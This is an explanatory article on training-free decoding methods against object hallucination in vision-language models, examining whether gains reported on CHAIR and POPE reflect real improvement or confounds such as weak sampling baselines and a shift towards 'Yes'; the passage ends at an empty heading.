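# Do training-free fixes for vision-language hallucination work, or do the tests flatter them?

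## What are training-free fixes for hallucination, and how are they scored?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use such models to caption photographs and answer questions about them. Their best-known fault is object hallucination, which means naming an object in a caption when the image does not show it, or answering "Yes" when a user asks whether an absent object is there. Since 2023 many groups have proposed training-free methods against it. These methods take little compute to try because they leave the model's weights unchanged and change only what happens while the model generates text. Developers report the gains mainly on two tests, CHAIR and POPE.

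*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of hallucination that predates today's models. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one captioning system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. A second system correctly wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone". CIDEr, a standard score of overlap with captions written by people, gave 0.87 to the caption with the bench and 0.54 to the correct one. Because ordinary caption scores could reward such errors, Rohrbach and colleagues built CHAIR to count hallucinated objects.

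The usual explanation for the bench is that the model relied on word patterns in its training text, where some words tend to follow others. In another caption from the same work, a system mentioned a nonexistent fork with a plate of broccoli. A language model given only the preceding words also predicted "fork", while a model given only the image predicted "bowl", "broccoli" and "carrot". Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a related pattern in four vision-language models. On average, between 42 and 55 per cent of the objects a model hallucinated in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs that supplied much of the models' training data. Most training-free methods therefore aim to make models rely less on these patterns and more on the image.

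### From scores to words

A vision-language model converts the image into a sequence of image tokens and reads them together with the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

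Here z(w) is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. A token whose logit is higher than another's by d is exp(d) times as probable.

A decoding rule then picks the token. If four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, greedy decoding always picks the first. Direct sampling draws at random from the full distribution at temperature 1, so it picks the fourth token 5% of the time. The decoder divides all logits by the temperature before the softmax, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.9, it draws only from the first three tokens in this example.

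Beam search keeps several candidate texts in parallel and returns the most probable one. Suppose the most probable first token has probability 0.6 but its best continuation only 0.3, while the second most probable has probability 0.4 and a continuation at 0.9. Greedy decoding commits to the first path, with a joint probability of 0.18. A beam of two keeps both paths and returns the second, at 0.36. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that beam search can still miss the most probable text because it discards most candidates along the way.

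### Contrastive decoding

The largest share of the dispute concerns contrastive decoding. Here the model runs twice at every step, once normally and once with a deliberate impairment. A model that cannot see the image properly should fall back on habits of language. Whatever the impaired run favours more strongly than the normal run is then probably habit, and subtracting the impaired scores should remove it. With z(w) for the normal logit and z′(w) for the impaired one, the new score is

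z_new(w) = (1 + α) · z(w) − α · z′(w)

The number α sets the strength of the contrast, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. For example, suppose a model has written "A woman talking on a cell phone next to a", the photograph shows a car but no bench, and the only candidates for the next word are "car" and "bench".

| Token | Normal logit | Impaired logit | New logit at α = 1 | Probability before | Probability after |
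|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bench | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2 × 2.0 − 1.8 = 2.2 | 60% | 40% |
| car | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2 × 1.6 − 0.6 = 2.6 | 40% | 60% |

The impaired run lost most of the evidence for the car but kept its bias toward "bench", so the subtraction reverses the order. The logit for "bench" leads the logit for "car" by 0.4 in the normal run and by 1.2 in the impaired run. After the subtraction, the lead is 2 × 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.4, which puts "car" ahead.

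However, the formula contains no information about which word is right. If the impaired run had given "bench" 0.8 and "car" 1.2, the new lead for "bench" would have been 2 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2, and its probability would have risen from 60 to 77 per cent. Contrastive decoding helps only where the impaired run favours the hallucinated object more strongly than the normal run does. Whether it usually does is an empirical question, and much of the later criticism depends on the answer.

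Three contrastive methods recur in the literature, and they differ in what they impair. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) impairs the image. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add random noise to the image in many small steps, until the model can make out little of it. In their example, a photograph of a black banana among other fruit, the probability of the correct answer "black" falls as the noise grows, and the probability of the usual colours, yellow and green, rises.

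Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) alters the instruction rather than the image. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a role description such as "You are a confused object detector" before the user's request. They worked mainly with models in which the module that extracts image features also reads the instruction, so a misleading instruction can degrade the visual information that reaches the language model. In their tests on MSCOCO images, such prefixes made the models hallucinate more, even when the prefixes were meant to encourage confidence.

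ICD's original formula is z(w) − λ · z′(w), without the factor (1 + α). If λ = α / (1 + α), the common formula equals (1 + α) times ICD's score, so both put the tokens in the same order and greedy decoding picks the same one. Under sampling, the two formulas give different probabilities because the factor (1 + α) makes the common formula's distribution sharper.

Self-introspective decoding (SID), which Huo and colleagues published in 2024, creates its impaired run by removing most of the image tokens. The model first processes the image and instruction normally through its early layers. SID then ranks the image tokens by how much attention they have received and keeps only a few of the lowest-ranked ones for the impaired run. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that SID avoids disturbing the whole input because doing so can add so much noise that the impaired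 run no longer produces useful hallucinations. SID also needs less computation, since only the later layers run twice and the impaired run uses a much shorter sequence. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, write all three methods in the (1 + α) form, which makes them easy to compare.

All three need a safeguard, because subtraction can promote nonsense. At α = 1 the formula weights each token by p(w)² / p′(w), where p and p′ are its probabilities in the normal and the impaired run. A sensible word with probability 0.5 in both runs gets the weight 0.5. A nonsense word with probability 0.0001 in the normal run and 0.000000001 in the impaired run gets the weight 10, twenty times as much. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes the same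 danger for contrastive scores in general. The remedy is the plausibility constraint, which VCD took over from earlier work on text-only models. It keeps a token w only if

p(w) ≥ β · max p(v)

where both probabilities come from the normal run and the maximum is over the whole vocabulary. Every other token gets probability zero. With β = 0.1, the nonsense word would have needed a probability of at least 0.05 and drops out. The constraint also removes unlikely tokens from random draws when no subtraction takes place at all, which matters a good deal once the comparison is with direct sampling.

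### Methods that change attention or hidden states

Other methods intervene before the model has computed its final scores. At each layer, a model uses attention to weigh all earlier positions (image tokens, instruction and the text so far) and mix in information from them. OPERA (2023) builds on beam search. Its developers noticed that hallucinated objects often follow a stretch in which the model attends heavily to a few earlier text tokens, such as a full stop, as if these summarised everything before them. OPERA lowers the score of candidate texts that show this pattern, and if the pattern persists, it goes back to the heavily attended token and continues differently. PAI (2024) directly raises the model's attention to image tokens. It also subtracts the scores of a run without the image, which makes it partly a contrastive method. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through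 Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) gives some support for targeting attention to the image. For 500 samples captioned by LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reports that the strength of this attention predicts whether an object word is hallucinated. It also shows PAI adding a giraffe statue and a boat to a caption that had been correct, though this is one example, chosen by the developers of a competing method.

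Steering methods edit a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer. Typically, a developer records hidden states in two contrasting conditions, takes the average difference as a direction, and adds a multiple of that direction while the model writes. According to *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026), VTI and Nullu obtain one fixed correction for a whole dataset, by averaging features or by projecting away an unwanted component, while other methods use trained probes (small classifiers that read the hidden states) to guide the edit. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead selects the direction to suit the input, and claims a 20.2 per cent reduction in hallucinations on CHAIR. The label "training-free" is somewhat loose for this family. Of the 16 core studies Huang counted of methods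 that edit internal states, six needed example data for calibration, even though the model's weights stayed fixed. Steering may also have side effects. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) argues that existing steering directions reduce hallucination but also change how the model writes in general.

All these methods need access to logits, attention or hidden states, which commercial APIs seldom provide in full. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, especially LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, all released in 2023.

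### CHAIR and object recall

CHAIR scores captions against a list of the objects in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues limited it to the 80 kinds of object that MSCOCO annotates. The procedure splits a caption into words, makes plurals singular, and uses a list of synonyms to map words to objects, so that "player" counts as a person. It has to treat compounds carefully so that a hot dog does not count as a dog. The reference list combines the labels that annotators attached to regions of the image with the objects that people mentioned in their own captions. Using either source alone made the measured hallucination rate too high. For example, people call many things a "table" that the label "dining table" does not cover, and human captions often omit objects in plain view.

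CHAIR consists of two scores, and lower is better for both:

CHAIR_I = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Neither takes account of what a caption leaves out. For that a tester needs object recall, the share of annotated objects in the image that the caption mentions:

object recall = annotated objects mentioned / all annotated objects

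The caption with the bench mentions three objects on the list: a person ("woman"), a cell phone and a bench. The bench is hallucinated, so CHAIR_I is 1/3, or 0.33. The only caption in the set contains a hallucination, so CHAIR_S is 1.00. If the reference list for the photograph holds a person, a cell phone, a handbag and a car, the caption mentions two of the four, and object recall is 0.50.

The second system's caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", mentions two objects, both in the image. For the two captions together, CHAIR_I is 1/5 = 0.20 and CHAIR_S is 1/2 = 0.50. Object recall is 0.50 for each caption. An invented fence would not have changed these numbers, because fences are not among the 80 objects.

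### POPE and AMBER

Li and colleagues found that CHAIR scores depend on the wording of the instruction and the length of the caption, and they designed POPE to avoid both problems. POPE asks yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Their MSCOCO version uses 500 images with more than three annotated objects each. It asks six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so half of the correct answers are "Yes".

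The difficulty depends on how the tester picks the absent objects. In the random setting, the tester draws them at random from the whole list. In the popular setting, they are the most frequent objects in the dataset that are missing from the image. In the adversarial setting, they are the absent objects that most often appear with the objects in the image, such as a fork where there is a dining table. A model that relies on which objects usually appear together should do worst in this setting, and the models that Li and colleagues tested generally lost accuracy from the random to the adversarial setting.

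POPE reports five numbers, with "Yes" as the positive answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Precision is the share of its "Yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of questions about present objects that it answers "Yes". F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the yes-rate is the share of all questions that it answers "Yes". (Recall on POPE is a different quantity from object recall, which concerns captions.)

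Suppose a model faces 3,000 questions and answers "Yes" to 1,200 of the 1,500 about present objects and to 150 of the 1,500 about absent ones. Its accuracy is 2,550 / 3,000 = 85 per cent, its precision is 1,200 / 1,350 = 88.9 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent, which gives an F1 of 84.2 per cent. Its yes-rate is 45 per cent. The yes-rate matters because F1, which Li and colleagues chose as the main score, is lenient towards a model that always agrees. MultiModal-GPT, an early vision-language model, answered "Yes" to every question in the popular setting, so its 50 per cent accuracy and F1 of 66.7 per cent are no evidence that it used the image.

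AMBER, another 2023 benchmark, tests both free captions and yes/no answers. It scores captions against its own annotations, using a CHAIR-type measure and object recall, called Cover, so a tester can see errors and omissions side by side. Its yes/no questions cover the existence of objects, their attributes and their relations.

### The claim that started the debate

Leng and colleagues reported in 2023 that VCD raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points and accuracy by up to 5.8. They tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL on images from MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA in all three POPE settings, and averaged five runs with α = 1 and β = 0.1. VCD scored higher in all 27 comparisons. The largest F1 gain was for Qwen-VL on GQA in the popular setting, from 74.8 to 82.2. Most of that gain came from recall, which rose from 71.4 to 84.1, while precision rose from 78.6 to 80.5. Most of the other gains were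 between about 2.5 and 6.5 points.

The baseline in these comparisons, labeled "Regular" in the tables, was direct sampling, as Leng and colleagues stated. VCD also sampled, but from the modified distribution. An appendix adds greedy decoding and three other kinds of decoding rule, for one model in one POPE setting. But the headline figure compares sampling with both the subtraction and the plausibility constraint against sampling with neither, so it alone cannot show which of the two produced the gain.

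A confound is a difference between two test conditions, other than the one claimed, that could produce the measured gain. Five confounds bear on the results for training-free methods. The first is the sampling baseline, since a method can look good merely because the baseline draws unlikely tokens at random. The second is a general shift towards "Yes" on yes/no questions, which can raise the score of a model that said "No" too often, whether or not it identifies objects any better. The third is caption length, because a shorter caption has less room for mistakes. The fourth is lower recall, which can occur even at equal length when a method avoids errors by naming fewer objects, including ones that are in the image. The fifth is the choice of test, because a method that gains on POPE may lose on CHAIR, and readers can't tell if the developer reports only one of them.

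## How much of the gain comes from comparing with a weak sampling baseline?

The headline gains for VCD come from a comparison with direct sampling. The released code, DAMO-NLP-SG's *Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), has the same design, replacing the sampling function of a standard software library and running with sampling switched on. Direct sampling is an odd baseline for yes/no questions because each has one right answer, so variety in the replies is no benefit.

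### Why random draws lose points

Suppose a model gives its preferred answer the probability p, and the preferred answer is right for a share a of such questions. Greedy decoding always picks the preferred answer, so its accuracy is a. Direct sampling picks it only with probability p and otherwise picks the other answer, so its accuracy is a · p + (1 − a) · (1 − p). The difference is

loss from sampling = (1 − p) · (2a − 1)

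Sampling therefore lowers accuracy whenever the preferred answer is right more than half the time. If the model's probabilities match its accuracy, so that a = p, the loss is largest at p = 0.75, where greedy decoding gets 75 per cent right and sampling gets 62.5 per cent. A very confident model loses little because it rarely samples the other answer.

In tests by Yin and colleagues on MSCOCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.1 per cent with greedy decoding and 83.6 per cent with direct sampling in POPE's random setting. The gap was 3.4 points in both the popular and adversarial settings. Qwen-VL had a smaller gap, between 0.8 and 1.7 points.

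Within months of VCD's appearance, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 49 sampling settings without any contrast: 20 temperatures, 20 thresholds for nucleus sampling, and nine values of k for top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best temperature raised the mean F1 over the three MSCOCO settings from 79.5 to 84.0. On the same three tests, Leng and colleagues had reported a mean F1 of 84.5 for VCD, against 79.7 for direct sampling. Changing the temperature therefore gave most of VCD's gain, although the 84.0 is somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose the best setting using the test questions.

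### How the plausibility constraint repairs the draw

VCD's plausibility constraint can remove many of these random errors on its own. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether an image contains a cell phone. LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns a probability of 91.2 per cent to "No", the correct answer, and 8.8 per cent to "Yes", so direct sampling gets the question wrong 8.8 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to survive, which here is 9.12 per cent. "Yes" falls just short, so the model answers "No" every time, without any subtraction or any new information about the image.

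The cut-off for any question with two possible answers follows directly. If the less likely answer has probability q, the other has 1 − q, and the constraint drops the less likely one when

q < β · (1 − q), which means q < β / (1 + β)

At β = 0.1 the cut-off is 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. It rises to 16.7 per cent at β = 0.2 and 33.3 per cent at β = 0.5. At β = 1 it reaches 50 per cent, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

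Many answers exceed the 10-to-1 odds that β = 0.1 requires. For the MSCOCO questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes", Bendre and colleagues measured a median lead of 3.16 between the logits of "Yes" and "No", or odds of about 24 to 1. The constraint therefore leaves a single answer on at least half of these questions. Leng and colleagues, who developed VCD, wrote that the constraint often retains only one token when the model is confident, and they presented this as protection against harmful effects of the subtraction.

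However, the constraint only partly fixes the problem at β = 0.1. When the model is split 75 to 25 on a question, it still samples its answer, and sampling lowers accuracy most on such questions. The claim by Yin and colleagues that the constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding is therefore accurate only when the model is confident.

### POPE with the constraint and no contrast

To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues ran direct sampling with the constraint but without any subtraction. Their main test used GQA images, on which the models answer "Yes" about half the time, so a general push towards "Yes" should not automatically help. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The greedy scores come from a separate table in the same paper.

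| Model and POPE setting | Direct sampling | Constraint alone | ICD | SID | VCD | Greedy, no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, random | 84.6 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
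| LLaVA-1.5-13B, popular | 80.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, adversarial | 78.2 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 82.2 |

The constraint alone improves on direct sampling in every row, and greedy decoding beats every sampled method by a wide margin. For these models, switching off sampling would have improved accuracy more than adding VCD to it.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for "nearly all the performance gains" of contrastive decoding. Their results support this for ICD and SID. ICD scores below the constraint alone in all nine comparisons, including three for Qwen-VL. SID scores below it in seven, ties in one and scores higher in one.

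The claim is too strong for VCD, which beats the constraint alone in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. On average, VCD gains 2.0 points over direct sampling and the constraint alone gains 1.4, about 70 per cent as much. The paper's text also reports an improvement of roughly 2.5 per cent from the constraint, although the largest gain in the GQA table is 1.6 points.

Results on the other image sets are more mixed. In the random setting on MSCOCO, VCD lifts LLaVA-1.5-7B by 4.2 points, and the constraint alone lifts it by only 1.8. The model answers "No" too often there, and VCD raises its yes-rate from 39.8 to 46.4 per cent, so much of the remaining 2.4 points may come from a shift towards "Yes". On A-OKVQA images, VCD scores 0.6 to 1.3 points lower than the constraint alone with the same model in all three settings.

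The ICD results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO and A-OKVQA call for caution. In all six settings, ICD's accuracy, F1 and yes-rate match those of the constraint alone to the last decimal. Independent rounds of sampling are unlikely to match so closely. Either ICD's contrast changed almost no answers there, or both sets of results come from the same run.

VCD's small lead on GQA doesn't necessarily mean that the subtraction helps the model use the image. At α = 1, the VCD formula doubles the normal logits before it subtracts the impaired ones. If the normal run gives "No" 70 per cent and the impaired run gives both answers equal logits, the subtraction doesn't change the probabilities, but the doubling raises "No" to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84 per cent. Doubling the logits is the same as halving the temperature, and it makes random errors rarer whether or not the impaired run contains any information.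 Sampling with the constraint alone lacks this sharpening, so it is not a fully matched control. A comparison at a lower temperature would be needed to separate the effect of the sharpening from that of the subtraction.

### The same pattern on other tests

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on tests that few developers of contrastive methods had used. MME consists of yes/no questions about perception (such as the number or colour of objects) and cognition (such as simple calculation). NoCaps tests captioning of objects outside the usual MSCOCO set. LLaVA-Bench has 60 open-ended questions about 24 images, and a language model grades the replies.

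| Test | Direct sampling | Constraint alone | VCD | SID | Greedy, no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1282.1 | 1392.4 | 1361.7 | 1364.6 | 1475.1 |
| MME cognition | 286.7 | 302.6 | 278.6 | 284.1 | 349.6 |
| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 23.2 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 25.2 | 21.6 |
| CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| NoCaps | 81.4 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 64.3 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 65.7 |

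VCD and SID both include the constraint, so the difference between their columns and the constraint-alone column is the effect of the contrast. That effect is negative on all six measures, which is stronger evidence than the POPE results, where VCD kept a small lead.

The MME perception row is especially informative because VCD's gain there almost exactly matches the one its developers reported for LLaVA-1.5, a rise from 1,279 to 1,364. The constraint alone gives a larger gain, and greedy decoding gives more than twice VCD's.

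### What VCD's developers tested themselves

In their appendix, Leng and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with and without VCD under five decoding rules other than direct sampling, using the random setting of POPE. The table lists these results and their main result for direct sampling, ordered from the least to the most accurate baseline.

| Decoding rule | Accuracy without VCD | Accuracy with VCD | Gain |
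|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 50), temperature 1.5 | 79.28 | 86.97 | 7.69 |
| Top-k (k = 50) | 83.04 | 87.49 | 4.45 |
| Direct sampling | 83.29 | 87.73 | 4.44 |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) | 84.91 | 87.82 | 2.91 |
| Top-k (k = 50), temperature 0.7 | 85.17 | 87.94 | 2.77 |
| Greedy decoding | 87.10 | 88.49 | 1.39 |

VCD helps under every rule, which its developers took as evidence of its versatility. But the size of the gain depends almost entirely on the baseline. Accuracy varies between the rules by 7.8 points without VCD and by 1.5 points with it. The more randomness a rule allows, the more VCD appears to contribute, as one would expect if much of its effect comes from suppressing random errors.

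Under greedy decoding, the gain is 1.39 points, less than a third of the gain under direct sampling. This is still large compared with the standard deviation of 0.28 between runs. It must come from the contrast, because greedy decoding always takes the top token, which the constraint never removes. Precision fell from 97.3 to 91.8 per cent while recall rose from 76.3 to 84.6, which suggests that the model became more likely to answer "Yes".

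In a second experiment, the same developers tested the constraint more directly by varying β on MME while keeping the contrast fixed. With β = 0, which switches the constraint off, VCD scored 1,299 on perception, only 20 points above direct sampling in their main results and well within the variation between runs. It scored 1,341 at β = 0.1 and 1,474 at β = 0.5. They took the rise as proof that the constraint is important for reducing hallucination. A simpler explanation is that a higher β removes more of the randomness. The score at β = 0.5 is almost identical to the 1,475 that Yin and colleagues measured for greedy decoding without any contrast, though the two figures come from different research groups and may be close partly by luck.

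### Captions

Sampling a caption involves many random draws, and each one can go wrong. Suppose the unlikely tokens below the constraint's cut-off have a combined probability of 2 per cent at every step. The chance of drawing none of them over 100 tokens is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. The model continues from the tokens already drawn, so one stray draw can lead to further invented detail.

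Bendre and colleagues extended the constraint-alone test to captions and to two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They first measured how far the constraint pushes sampled text towards greedy text. Their measure takes the distinct tokens of two answers and divides the number they share by the number that occur in either, so identical sets score 1. On the LLaVA-Bench questions, the similarity between constrained and greedy answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B developed as follows:

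| β | Similarity to greedy text | Similarity to directly sampled text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no constraint) | 0.339 | 0.279 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.314 |
| 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.583 | 0.342 |
| 1.0 | 0.968 | 0.351 |

Similarity to greedy text rises with β on all three models, but at the usual β = 0.1 the change is small, from 0.339 to 0.405, and the confidence intervals overlap. Bendre and colleagues stress that at this setting the constrained text is closer to greedy text than to a direct sample. The same is true at β = 0, where the constraint removes nothing, so this comparison is not evidence of an effect. A caption written with β = 0.1 is still a sampled caption, so if it contains fewer hallucinations, this is more likely because the constraint removed the most improbable words than because the caption became more like greedy text.

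It does contain fewer. The table below gives CHAIR scores for descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images. The instruction was to describe each image in detail, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Each cell gives CHAIR_S followed by CHAIR_I, and lower is better for both.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4 / 17.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 33.5 / 9.1 |
| VCD, β = 0.1 | 57.2 / 17.4 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 33.5 / 9.5 |
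| SID, β = 0.1 | 51.8 / 15.0 | 29.6 / 9.9 | 33.2 / 9.3 |
| Constraint alone, β = 0.1 | 53.4 / 16.3 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 29.7 / 8.4 |
| Greedy, no contrast | 50.0 / 13.9 | 22.8 / 7.3 | 29.4 / 8.1 |

Greedy decoding scores best on every model. The constraint alone achieves more than 90 per cent of greedy decoding's improvement in CHAIR_S on the two newer models, and about half on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Adding VCD's contrast to the constraint makes CHAIR_S worse by 3.8 to 5.3 points. Adding SID's contrast makes it worse by 6.1 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 3.5 on InternVL3, but improves it by 1.6 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The 1.6-point improvement is weak evidence, because a share near 50 per cent in a single run over 500 captions has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

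The case for greedy decoding is less clear on open-ended questions. On LLaVA-Bench, Bendre and colleagues found that greedy decoding scored best for all three models. With LLaVA-1.5-7B it scored 62.1, against 56.1 for direct sampling and 56.7 for the constraint alone. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that a higher temperature or a looser nucleus threshold improved open-ended replies on the same benchmark. Both studies used a language model as judge, which may reward detail as well as accuracy. The right baseline therefore depends on the task and the method. For methods that build on beam search, such as OPERA, the right baseline is beam search.

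### Does the contrast single out hallucinated objects?

The subtraction is supposed to push hallucinated objects down. Bendre and colleagues tested this on the individual tokens. At α = 1, the new score of a token equals its normal logit plus an adjustment

d(w) = z(w) − z′(w)

The adjustment d raises a token's score when positive and lowers it when negative. Among the object words the models generated, all three methods raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than they lowered them, on all three models. For VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, d was positive for 66.5 per cent of hallucinated objects and 61.1 per cent of real ones.

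Those figures overstate the failure. When the contrast successfully lowers a hallucinated word's score, the word usually doesn't appear in the caption, so the words that do appear are a biased sample. A supplementary analysis avoids much of this problem by counting all object words among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step. In that analysis, VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B was close to chance, raising the scores of 53.3 per cent of real objects and 49.7 per cent of hallucinated ones. In seven of the nine combinations of model and method, the scores of real and hallucinated objects mostly moved in the same direction. SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B was the one clear exception, raising 58.7 per cent of real objects and lowering 61.2 per cent of hallucinated ones.

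The sign of the adjustment is also an imperfect measure, because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If a method raises every candidate but raises the real objects more, it still favours the real ones. The average adjustments among the candidates put SID in a better light than the signs do:

| Method and model | Mean d, real objects | Mean d, hallucinated objects | Difference |
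|---|---|---|---|
| VCD, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.045 |
| VCD, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.327 | −0.250 | −0.077 |
| VCD, InternVL3-8B | −0.027 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| SID, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.505 | −0.193 | 0.698 |
| SID, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.565 | 0.225 | 0.340 |
| SID, InternVL3-8B | 1.084 | 0.428 | 0.656 |

The differences are negligible for VCD and ICD. For SID, they favor real objects on all three models, and a difference of 0.7 doubles the odds of a real object relative to a hallucinated one. But these are averages over many steps, and a real and a hallucinated object seldom compete for the same place in a sentence, so the advantage may rarely decide which word the model writes. SID's poor CHAIR scores on the newer models also suggest this. Still, the paper's conclusion that the adjustment "carries no hallucination-specific signal" fits VCD and ICD better than SID.

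In the last experiment in this group, Bendre and colleagues replaced the adjustment with random noise. They drew the noise from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the real adjustments, kept the constraint at β = 0.1, and averaged the scores over three runs on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Noise modelled on VCD gave a CHAIR_S of 51.4, compared with 57.2 for VCD itself. Noise modelled on SID gave 51.5, compared with 51.8 for SID.

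This is damaging for VCD, because captions were better when noise took the place of its distorted image. The result for SID proves less. SID scored the same as noise, so its adjustment brought no measurable benefit over noise in this test. That doesn't mean the adjustment is itself noise, and the averages above suggest it is not.

Noise contains no information about the image, so it should do no better than the constraint alone, which scored 53.4. Yet both noise versions scored about 2 points higher. Chance or some difference in set-up must explain this, and either would make other gaps of this size doubtful. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of contrastive methods, limits set-up differences on AMBER by giving every method the same prompts, random seeds and sampling settings.

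### Why the two re-tests disagree about SID

The two groups agree that VCD does not usefully improve LLaVA-1.5's captions over direct sampling, but they disagree on SID. Yin and colleagues found that SID raised CHAIR_S from 23.2 to 25.2, while Bendre and colleagues found that it lowered CHAIR_S from 57.4 to 51.8 on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The baselines may help explain why the gains differ. With direct sampling and no contrast, Yin and colleagues found a hallucinated object in fewer than a quarter of captions, while Bendre and colleagues found one in more than half. The most plausible cause is caption length. Bendre and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions and set a generous limit. Yin and colleagues do not state their instruction or token limit, but a score of 23 suggests much shorter captions. A short caption names mainly the obvious objects, about which the model is rarely wrong, so a method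 has little to correct. The constraint alone also gained less in Yin and colleagues' test, at 0.8 points compared with 4.0 in Bendre and colleagues' test.

Length may not fully explain the disagreement. Yin and colleagues do not give their value of β either, and a rise of 2 points could be chance. SID's gain also shrinks to 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3 on InternVL3, so the results disagree on only one model. On that model, SID's adjustment pushed real and hallucinated objects in opposite directions, which makes a real effect on long captions plausible. Even there, SID with sampling did not match greedy decoding without contrast.

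## Do gains on yes/no questions show better seeing or a shift towards "Yes"?

VCD still raises accuracy on some POPE questions when both it and the baseline use greedy decoding, which removes random sampling from the comparison. Yin and colleagues argue that this gain comes from a general push towards "Yes". They ran VCD and SID with greedy decoding and recorded both accuracy and yes-rate. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in per cent, with accuracy first and yes-rate second. An unbiased model would have a yes-rate of about 50.

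| Images and POPE setting | Greedy | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 87.1 / 39.2 | 88.6 / 46.4 | 87.9 / 42.4 |
| MSCOCO, popular | 85.8 / 40.4 | 86.2 / 48.8 | 85.1 / 45.1 |
| MSCOCO, adversarial | 83.6 / 42.6 | 81.9 / 53.1 | 82.3 / 47.9 |
| GQA, random | 89.4 / 45.5 | 88.0 / 53.6 | 88.8 / 49.1 |
| GQA, popular | 84.0 / 50.8 | 82.5 / 59.1 | 82.9 / 55.0 |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9 / 53.9 | 78.0 / 63.3 | 79.9 / 57.8 |

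Both methods raise the yes-rate in every row, but they raise accuracy only on MSCOCO, where the model answers "Yes" too rarely. Even there, VCD's gain averages 0.1 points across the three settings.

The other models follow the same pattern. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL answer "Yes" to between 38 and 43 per cent of the MSCOCO questions, and VCD improves accuracy in seven of nine comparisons. On A-OKVQA and GQA, the two LLaVA models answer "Yes" to between 44 and 55 per cent with greedy decoding, and VCD lowers accuracy in all twelve comparisons.

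### Hits and false alarms

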